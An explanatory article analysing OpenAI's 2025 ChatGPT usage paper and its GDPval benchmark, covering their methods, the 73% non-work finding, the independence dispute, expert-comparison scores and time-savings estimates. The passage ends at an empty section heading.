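# OpenAI's 2025 economic studies: the ChatGPT usage paper and GDPval

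## What did the two studies set out to measure, and who ran them?

In September 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published two studies of artificial intelligence and the economy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large random sample of users' messages to ChatGPT by purpose. It came out on 15 September as Working Paper 34255 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 September, introduced a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote up assignments from their own work, and other professionals then compared the models' results with the human ones.

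Press coverage of the usage paper focused on its finding that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. GDPval drew attention because the best models performed nearly as well as the experts.

### Use and capability

The usage paper measures what people now ask ChatGPT for, with the accounts and habits they already have, while GDPval measures what a model can produce when given a professional's assignment and the files that go with it. What people use a model for may not match what it can do well. A model may be able to draft a legal memo that no lawyer thinks of asking it for, and people may keep asking a chatbot for things it does badly.

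Before the usage paper, most public evidence on use came from surveys. Chatterji and colleagues studied the messages themselves, partly because people do not always report their own behaviour accurately. Their main sample runs from May 2024 to June 2025 and covers the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). Two earlier papers also classified chatbot conversations, but ChatGPT has far more users than the products in those papers, so Chatterji's team expects its data to be closer to the average chatbot user. In *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, a podcast episode from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, traced the project to a question one of his Berkeley teachers used to ask, "what's going on here?"

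Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption rates, usage patterns and estimates of AI's contribution to GDP are "lagging indicators". Electricity, airplanes and computers often took years or decades to get from invention to general use, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change. A direct test of what models can do should give an earlier indication. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, makes the same argument using the internet and smartphones as examples. Patwardhan and colleagues cite *How People Use ChatGPT*, then only days old, among the usage studies they consider informative but late.

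The history is a good reason to think that usage in 2025 understates what AI will eventually do, but a much weaker reason to think that a capability score can measure what usage misses. If rules and procedures can hold a technology back for decades, we can't tell from a model's ability to write a good audit report when accounting firms will rely on it, or how many accountants they will employ when they do. Patwardhan and colleagues cite Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer, which argued that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around them.

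ChatGPT also doesn't fit the slow-adoption pattern well, because individuals adopted it quickly. By July 2025, less than three years after its launch, it had 700 million weekly users, about 10% of the world's adults, and Chatterji and colleagues know of no precedent for that speed. Firms may still be slow to reorganise, but a sample of consumer accounts is a poor way to measure that.

### O*NET, the shared list of tasks

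Both research teams used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to describe what work consists of. O*NET breaks each occupation into short task statements. For penetration testers, whom firms pay to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses, one statement is "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests." O*NET uses surveys to rate how frequent, important and relevant each task is to the occupation. It also groups tasks under broader headings that apply across occupations, the broadest of which are 41 general work activities such as "Making Decisions and Solving Problems".

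Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to assign each message to one of 332 intermediate work activities in O*NET, then followed O*NET's hierarchy to group these into 41 general ones. A request to tidy up meeting notes can therefore count as documenting information whether a nurse or a sales manager sends it. This makes occupations comparable but loses much of what is particular to each.

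Patwardhan and colleagues first use O*NET to choose occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Retail trade had only four, so the total was 44. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled every O*NET task as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of its three ratings, each scaled to a maximum of 1, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

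Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a penetration tester had just three tasks:

| Task | Digital? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in a network | Yes | 0.9 |
| Writing up the results | Yes | 0.6 |
| Trying the doors of the client's building | No | 0.5 |

The digital tasks carry 1.5 of a total weight of 2.0, or 75%, and the occupation qualifies.

The rule admits some occupations that few people would call desk work, including registered nurses, recreation workers and first-line supervisors of police. GDPval tests only the part of their work that produces a digital file, so a score for nurses covers care plans and records but not bedside care. In its announcement, OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point for the first version.

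O*NET's other job in GDPval is to check coverage. The professionals tagged their assignments with the O*NET tasks that these involved, and Patwardhan and colleagues then counted what they had. For the gold subset, the 220 assignments that OpenAI has made public, the count looks like this:

| O*NET level | Total | In the gold subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| General work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
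| Individual tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |

GDPval covers "the majority" of work activities, as its abstract states, when they are counted by broad heading, but its public set covers about one in seven individual tasks.

### The authors and the state of review

The usage paper grew out of a visit to OpenAI's offices by David Deming, a Harvard labour economist who has since become dean of Harvard College. Deming presented his survey research on AI adoption, and Chatterji proposed a joint study of the company's internal data. Chatterji dates the visit to 2024 in OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recording of a public event, while Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) dates it to "last spring".

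Of the seven authors, Deming is the only one without an OpenAI affiliation. Thomas Cunningham, Carl Yan Shan and Kevin Wadman worked at the company. Chatterji also holds a chair at Duke, and Zoë Hitzig and Christopher Ong had posts at both OpenAI and Harvard. GDPval has 19 authors, all listed under OpenAI's name. The GDPval team thanks Chatterji and Cunningham, among many others, for discussion, assistance and review.

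An NBER working paper has not been through journal review. Economists circulate such papers to collect comments first, and Chatterji said at the September event that the team wanted feedback and planned to submit a revised version to a journal. GDPval has since passed peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) changed their 2025 description of the benchmark from "economically valuable tasks" to "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks", which is slightly narrower and better fits how they chose the occupations.

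### The dispute over independence

OpenAI supplied the data for the usage paper, employed nearly everyone who wrote the two studies, and sells the products they are about. It also wants policymakers to read the results. In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), Chatterji recommends the usage paper to elected officials and government staff as a picture of how consumers use AI.

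In December 2025, Wired reported that Cunningham, the usage paper's second author, had left OpenAI in September, the month the paper appeared. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), an account of the Wired story, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the economics team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Wired attributed this to unnamed sources, who also said that at least one other team member had left. Some people told the magazine that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on economic harms such as job losses. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, writes that Cunningham accused the team of acting as a "propaganda arm", a stronger phrase than the one eWeek quotes.

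OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's "rigorous analysis" covers disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had already written internally that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he added that the company is also "an actor in the world" that brings AI into being, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes."

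Kwon's message partly concedes Cunningham's point. Unlike a university department, a team that has to answer for the outcomes it studies has more than accuracy to consider. OpenAI's recruiting also supports the point, since its *Senior Economist* job notice gives the team the task of helping to shape "both internal strategy and the global conversation" about AI and growth.

Hitzig, another author of the usage paper, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

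Neither departure shows an error in the papers. Cunningham now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and his staff page there, *Tom Cunningham*, lists the ChatGPT research without reservation. His reported complaint is about which research gets written up and published. A company can give the public a one-sided picture even if every paper it publishes is accurate, because it can withhold unwelcome papers or leave researchers no time to write them.

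The two studies offer evidence in both directions on that question. GDPval's graders ranked a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, first, and OpenAI included that result in its announcement, which would be unlikely in a pure marketing exercise. The concern with the usage paper is more about framing and scope. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*, moves from the narrowing of demographic gaps among users to the company's belief that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", which no count of messages could establish. The paper's sample also leaves out company accounts, the programming tool Codex, and the software that other firms build on OpenAI's models, where one would first look for AI taking over paid work. Chatterji has been open about this, and said on the Duke podcast that much of the work side is still "to be discovered".

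OpenAI has since started an Economist in Residence programme, which it describes as bringing economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work. Participants include Annie Liang of Northwestern University. The programme lets more people see the data, though they do so as members of the company's team.

### What outsiders can check

GDPval is the easier of the two studies to test. Anyone can download the prompts and reference files for the 220 gold tasks, judge whether they resemble real work, and run a new model on them. The other 1,100 tasks are not public. Repeating the grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three professionals grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour on average. OpenAI offers a cheaper automated grader, but it runs on GPT-5, one of the models under test, and OpenAI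 does not consider it a full substitute for human experts.

In an appendix to the usage paper, Chatterji and colleagues print most of the prompts they gave the classifying model, and in another they explain how they validated them. Part of that validation used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. Another team could run the same prompts on WildChat and see whether it agrees with the labels.

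It could not do so on the messages behind the published percentages, because only OpenAI holds them. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) describes the researchers' access as "privileged" and credits them for the care they took over privacy. That care also makes the results harder to verify. OpenAI states that software sorted users' messages and that the researchers did not read them. The human checks on the classifier therefore come from WildChat, whose contributors volunteered their conversations and may not write like the other 700 million users. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary users' messages than on those from WildChat.

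## How do people use ChatGPT, and is most of it really not for work?

Chatterji and colleagues found that about 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. This figure is reliable for those accounts, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work people do with AI, because the number of work messages more than tripled over the same year.

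### How a message got its label

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI gave the figure as 1.5 million in its announcement and didn't explain the difference. Software first removed names and other identifying details. GPT-5 then labelled individual messages, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context.

"How People Use ChatGPT" classifies each message separately, using up to ten earlier messages as context. This is a compromise. Many people keep one long conversation that jumps from recipes to spreadsheets, so a single label for the whole conversation would tell readers little, but a message such as "make it shorter" is hard to classify without the messages before it.

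The model labeled each message by whether it was part of paid work, its topic, the user's intent, how satisfied the user seemed, and the closest O*NET work activity. It had no information about the user, not even an occupation, though such information would probably have made the labels more accurate. For example, a request to polish an email about a broken boiler is work if the sender manages the building but not if they rent a flat there, and the text may not show which.

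The team checked the labels against human judgments of WildChat conversations. The website Thoughtful Technologist objects that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another. The sample may also include few conversations about work, the label that matters most here. Willison (2024) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 458 WildChat queries, in which 15% concerned work or business and 18% homework. If the 149 conversations had a similar mix, only about 22 were about work.

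A bigger sample would not show whether the boiler email was really for work, because the human judges read the same text as the model. Their agreement with the model can show that it classifies messages much as people do.

To study use by occupation and education, the researchers used a data clean room, a secure system that accepts only approved queries and returns only totals, here for groups of at least 100 users. According to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, work made up 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with graduate education. All three are well above the 27% for all users in June 2025. Part of the gap may come from including earlier months, when work's share was higher, and part from including only people with employment records. The ranking of the three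 groups is still useful, but the percentages probably don't apply to other users.

### What people ask for

In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each. Early users were mostly men, but OpenAI reports that among users with typically masculine or feminine first names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. ChatGPT grew more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Adults under 26 send nearly half of all messages, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

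Three topics account for nearly 80% of what they send, as Chatterji and colleagues found:

| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, creative ideas |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing, drafting, translation |
| Seeking Information | 21.3% | Facts about people and places, products, recipes |

The Seeking Information category is the closest to ordinary web search. Practical Guidance is more tailored, as when someone asks for a training plan and then has ChatGPT adjust it for a bad knee. In more than half of Writing messages, users give ChatGPT their own text to edit, critique or translate. Writing is the most common use at work, accounting for about 40% of work messages.

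Computer programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, a small share given its prominence in public discussion of AI. However, the sample excludes the specialised tools that many programmers use.

Relationships and Personal Reflection accounts for 1.9% of messages. A Harvard Business Review article had ranked "Therapy and Companionship" as the top use of generative AI, based on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People post about experiences that seem worth telling, and few would post about translating an email, so message counts are much better evidence of how common each use is. Even so, 1.9% of 18 billion weekly messages is about 340 million.

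Classified by intent, 49% of messages are Asking, 40% are Doing and 11% are Expressing. A request for a finished cover letter is Doing, while a question about whether to apply for the job is Asking. Doing makes up 56% of messages at work, a figure that eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) takes from the paper. If work is about 30% of all messages, then roughly 17 in every 100 messages ask for output at work and about 23 ask for output outside it.

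The researchers also ranked O*NET work activities within each occupation group. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" came first or second in every group with enough data to rank at least two activities. It ranked above anything to do with selling in sales, and above teaching in education. This supports their conclusion that ChatGPT creates value largely through decision support. I would be a little careful with that conclusion, though, because the category is broad enough to include almost any request for advice, and some of the similarity between occupations may come from how activities are categorized.

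### Where the 73% comes from

Start with 100 messages in June 2024. By the classifier's count, 53 were non-work and 47 were work. Over the next year the number of non-work messages grew 8-fold and the number of work messages 3.4-fold:

| | June 2024 | Growth | June 2025 | Share in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-work | 53 | 8.0× | 424 | 73% |
| Work | 47 | 3.4× | 160 | 27% |
| Total | 100 | 5.8× | 584 | 100% |

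Work's share of messages fell by 20 percentage points even though work use more than tripled. A 27% share of the 18 billion weekly messages sent in July 2025 is nearly 5 billion work messages a week. The share fell because non-work use grew faster, not because people tried ChatGPT at work and gave up on it.

A topic's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Technical Help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% over the year, but total volume grew almost sixfold, so the number of technical messages more than doubled.

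More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use took place within sign-up cohorts, meaning groups of people who joined at about the same time. People who already had accounts were using ChatGPT more for things outside work. Differences between newcomers and early enthusiasts explain a smaller part of the shift.

The same pattern could also appear if people moved their work to company accounts. For example, an employee who used to draft reports on a personal account might switch to one bought by their employer. If they then used the personal account only for things like recipes and holiday plans, its work share would drop to zero, even if they were using ChatGPT for work more than before. The cohort data can't distinguish this from a real shift towards personal use.

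### How robust is the majority?

Classifier errors are unlikely to overturn the finding that most messages are not for work. The classifier labelled 73% of messages in June 2025 as non-work. For the true share to be below half, nearly a third of those would have to be work messages, with no mistakes in the other direction. The work label is uncertain enough that the 73% could easily be a few points off, but an error large enough to bring it below half would be hard to miss, even with 149 test conversations.

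Business accounts are a more serious omission. Including them would raise the share of work messages, but not to a majority of ChatGPT use. In July 2025, non-work messages on the consumer plans outnumbered work messages by about 8 billion a week. *The State of Enterprise AI*, OpenAI's December 2025 report, counted more than 7 million workplace seats. To close the gap, each seat would have to account for more than 1,100 messages a week, compared with an average of 26 per consumer.

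The enterprise report matters for the trend because it shows that weekly messages on ChatGPT Enterprise grew about eightfold in a year. Work messages on the consumer plans grew much more slowly and non-work messages about as fast, though the two one-year periods don't quite match. One would expect this pattern if some work were moving from personal accounts to company ones.

Non-work messages include schoolwork, so the category is broader than leisure, especially with so many users under 26. An essay for a history class is work in the everyday sense, but it counts as non-work because it is unpaid. Tutoring and Teaching makes up 10.2% of all messages, or more than 260 million a day. Taking all of it out would lower the non-work share from 73% to about 63%. The true share for study must be higher than 10.2%, because requests to edit a school essay are counted under Writing.

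*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), which comes from outside OpenAI despite having a similar title to OpenAI's paper, also found that most use was personal in all four countries. It draws on 202,590 conversations that 1,252 users donated, a different sample that OpenAI didn't select. Coursework was about as common as work. People who donate their chats may be unusual, and they may withhold work chats for confidentiality, which would inflate the share of personal use.

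The four-country paper found more emotional use than the usage paper did. Expressive conversations grew over three years to a fifth or more of the total, compared with 11% for Expressing in OpenAI's data. But the two papers define the category differently. In the four-country paper, an expressive conversation combines a personal disclosure with a concrete request, as when someone describes a painful break-up and then asks how to tell the children. OpenAI's classifier might well file that conversation under Asking or Doing.

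The last difficulty is that message counts do not measure how much time people saved or how much the answers were worth. A lawyer may save an afternoon with one message, while someone else sends thirty to get a picture of their dog, and the second person's use then counts thirty times as much. So even if 73% of messages are unrelated to work, most of the economic value could come from either work or non-work use.

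### The value of unpaid use

Chatterji and colleagues say that using ChatGPT outside work has economic value too. Most economic research on AI has focused on productivity in paid work, but they argue that the effect on home production is "on a similar scale and possibly larger." GDP would mostly exclude this effect. If ChatGPT helps someone plan a week of cheap, healthy meals, the family is better off, but measured output may not change.

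*How People Use ChatGPT* cites a 2025 estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gives US users a consumer surplus, meaning value beyond what they pay, of at least $97 billion a year. The estimate is based on their finding that users would want about $98 to give up generative AI for a month.

That is a large benefit, and it supports the claim that there is substantial value outside the GDP figures. But the estimate doesn't show how that value compares with gains at work, because someone who uses a chatbot for both job applications and office reports will have both in mind when naming a price. It also depends on people knowing how much they would lose in a month without the tools.

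Not all non-work use is home production, either. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, explain the usual test: an activity is production if you could in principle hand it to someone else. Planning menus and filling in a tax form count. Chatting for fun does not, because nobody else can enjoy the conversation for you. Learning is harder to classify, since you can hire a tutor but not someone to learn French for you. The non-work 73% therefore includes study and leisure as well as home production.

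The value of unpaid household work is certainly large. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published an official estimate in *Unpaid Household Work* in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the total in the title of *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn’t counted in GDP*. However, much of that work is cooking, cleaning and care, which involve physical tasks a chatbot cannot do.

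Google's data on its Gemini assistant support this. Coyle and colleagues compare the topics of Gemini conversations with how Americans spend their time. Education, household management and access to services such as banking make up a much larger share of the conversations than of people's days, while cooking and housework make up a smaller one. The gap is widest for government and civic obligations, which take up little of most people's time but are tedious enough that people want help with them.

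Coyle and colleagues also point out that a technology can make official productivity look worse by moving work into the home. If thousands of people use a chatbot to fill in their forms instead of paying someone to do it, GDP no longer includes that service, even though the work is still being done. This strengthens the case for counting home production alongside paid work, but it doesn't show how much AI contributes to home production.

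### Work moves to agents

The 73% figure is from June 2025, before many people were handing long tasks to AI agents, which can open files, run programs and carry out a job in many steps. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released that June, analysed use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work. It found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers.

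Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Johnston and colleagues found a similar but slower and more uneven shift at other organisations. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has also risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

This makes message counts an even worse measure of how much people use AI for work, because one Codex request may represent a full day's work. If professionals keep moving their work to tools like Codex, the non-work share of ChatGPT messages could keep rising even as people use AI for more work.

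Codex was still small compared with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users, or about 200 for every Codex user. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, notes that all the Codex figures come from the company that sells it. OpenAI's employees are also a poor sample of office workers in general, because they work at the firm that makes the tool, so the shift among outside organisations is the more useful finding.

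### A benchmark for everyday tasks

OpenAI has also begun to test its models on tasks outside work. *LifeVal*, a benchmark it published on 2 November 2026, covers everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and completing government paperwork. It tests models on home production in roughly the way GDPval tests them on paid work.

To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what they would most like a personal AI assistant to help with, according to *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. One task is to find a suitable kindergarten after a move and enrol the child. The model has to weigh location, budget and the commute, whereas a simple list of kindergartens would once have been an acceptable answer.

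Scores on OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark rose quickly and then levelled off. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), gives averages over 169 tasks of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or the scoring code, so outsiders can't repeat the test or run a competitor's model on it. This makes LifeVal less open than GDPval, which has 220 public tasks.

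An average of 80% also doesn't mean that a model finishes four out of five errands. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) is a stricter test, with 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications, where later steps depend on earlier ones. The best setup fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no setup finished a project. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but whole projects are closer to what a household needs. A parent with an almost complete kindergarten application still has to find out what is missing. When Chua ran some of the subtasks on their own, under the same scoring criteria, the models did substantially better than they had within the full projects.

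## How close did GDPval find AI to industry experts, and what does that say about jobs?

In September 2025, professionals rated the best model's work in GDPval as good as or better than an expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for a newer model. Both scores come from self-contained assignments with clear instructions. A firm using the models on such assignments would save much less time than it might expect from the scores, because someone has to check the work. These assignments are also only part of anybody's job.

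### How the comparisons worked

People in GDPval's 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. To write the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. About one applicant in ten passed the screening, which included an interview, a background check and a quiz. Those who passed wrote 1,320 tasks, each of which went through at least three reviews.

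Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced. Half the tasks in the gold subset take an expert five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. An industrial engineer on the project singled out the redesign tasks as especially realistic. They came with detailed drawings and precise measurements, and a good answer had to account for visibility and walking distance. Other tasks call for a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a reply to a customer.

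For each comparison, a professional from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked the model's deliverable against the expert's without being told which was which. Graders may sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with a human 66% of the time. Random verdicts with no ties would agree 50% of the time.

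The automated grader's 66% agreement with human graders, an average over all the models, is not very impressive. OpenAI later split GPT-5's results into 35.5% wins and 3.3% ties, so a rule of always preferring the human's work would have agreed with graders about 63% of the time on GPT-5, and more often on weaker models.

Disagreement between graders matters less for a model's overall score, which rests on 1,980 comparisons, than for its score in a single occupation, which rests on only five tasks in the gold subset. A model's high score on accounting tasks, for example, could easily depend on which five the accountants happened to write.

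### What the models got right and wrong

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the experts on 47.6% of tasks. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.5%. In the 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues described Claude's result as "just over half" of the tasks. They corrected this to "just under half" in the ICLR version.

They also changed their account of GPT-5's strengths. In 2025 they credited it with accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. The ICLR version mentions only instruction following. Here are the reasons graders gave for preferring the human's work, as a share of all the samples from each model, with the paper's subtypes added together:

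| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Bad formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failure to follow instructions, such as leaving out a section or a whole file, is the most common reason for every model. GPT-5 made the fewest factual errors, but only by half a percentage point, and Claude was slightly better at following instructions. So the original wording about accuracy fits these numbers a little better than the revised one.

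The table's reasons cover about 18% of GPT-5's samples, but GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so most of the losses are unexplained. Factual errors may have been more common than the table's low numbers suggest, because a grader who rejected a report for a missing appendix may never have checked its figures.

Appearance noticeably affected the scores. Claude did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting them. The squares disappeared and, with some changes to the tools around the model, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A GDPval score therefore depends on the instructions and tools as well as the model.

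### How much time would a firm save?

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the models completed GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, and noted that this leaves out human oversight. In an appendix to the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens once someone checks the work. An expert gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

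T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time the expert would need alone. An expert needs 404 minutes on average and a review takes 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins or ties 39% of the time, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The raw 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 1.12-fold, a saving of 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

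Setting T equal to H in the formula shows that trying the model first saves time only if its win rate is above w = (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. Below that rate, the expert spends more time reviewing bad drafts than the good ones save. Even a model that always won would make the work only 404 / 113.5 ≈ 3.6 times faster, unless reviewing got quicker.

| Model | Win rate, with ties | Model alone | One try, then redo | Retry until good enough |
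|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column is probably too optimistic because it applies the average win rate to every attempt. If a model cannot do a particular task, each retry only adds another 109-minute review. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve the prompt after a bad draft and review the next one faster.

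A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes the expert redoes every task on which the model's work loses to an expert's. Other graders reviewed GPT-5's losses, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only that 29%, it would repeat about 18% of all tasks, and the expected time would fall to 185 minutes, a 2.2-fold gain. The quality standard a firm sets can affect the time saved more than switching to a new model does.

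About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or just under 2% of everything it produced, were catastrophic. These outputs were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches them all, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. As a rough estimate, if reviewers missed one catastrophe in ten, the savings would vanish once the average missed catastrophe cost about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or a badly drafted contract could cost more than that. The formula leaves out these mistakes, but it also leaves out the serious mistakes that experts make.

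### The brief does part of the work

Every GDPval task comes with the instructions and files needed to complete it, and the model cannot ask questions or revise its work after feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write, a step GDPval doesn't test. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people.

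Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the instructions helped by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates differ from those in the main results.

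GDPval's savings formula leaves out the time someone spends writing the instructions for a task. Graders rated 89% of the gold subset's prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life, and many professionals do get proper briefs. But someone else has to write those briefs. If a manager needed more than 44 minutes to explain a task that the expert would have understood from a two-line email, the saving from using GPT-5 would be gone.

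### Scores since 2025

OpenAI has continued to use GDPval in announcing new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that human experts preferred that model's work or called a tie in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* added results for later models, including competitors':

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
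| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

More than half of the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1%, while clear wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5.2 still won far more often than it lost, so OpenAI had good grounds for placing it at or above expert level on these tasks. But GPT-5.2's 70.9% score counts ties as well as wins, so it can sound like a more decisive victory than the graders reported.

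GPT-5.2 was also slower than GPT-5. OpenAI said it worked more than 11 times as fast as an expert, which means at most about 37 minutes per task. With the same review time as before, the formula gives a gain of about 1.5-fold. At that speed, GPT-5.5's higher win rate would raise the gain to just under twofold. Most of the remaining time would then go to review, so faster review would help more than a still higher win rate.

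OpenAI showed in 2025 that further training aimed at GDPval could raise an experimental GPT-5's score. Later scores are a little harder to interpret as a result, since the prompts for the gold subset have been public since September 2025. A developer can make a model better at producing the kinds of files GDPval requires without improving it equally at other office work.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Companies often drop a benchmark once scores approach the maximum, and GPT-5.5 had scored only two points higher than GPT-5.4.

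Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, and rates models with Elo points, a system borrowed from chess. In the firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored about 80 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 39% of direct comparisons with Sol.

Astra gained about 80 points on another of the firm's tests, AA-Briefcase, which uses projects that span several weeks and thousands of source files. Its analysis improved, but its presentation got worse. GDPval-AA alone therefore doesn't show that Astra is worse at professional work. A benchmark of single assignments may no longer detect the improvements that matter most for the strongest models.

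### Harder work, lower scores

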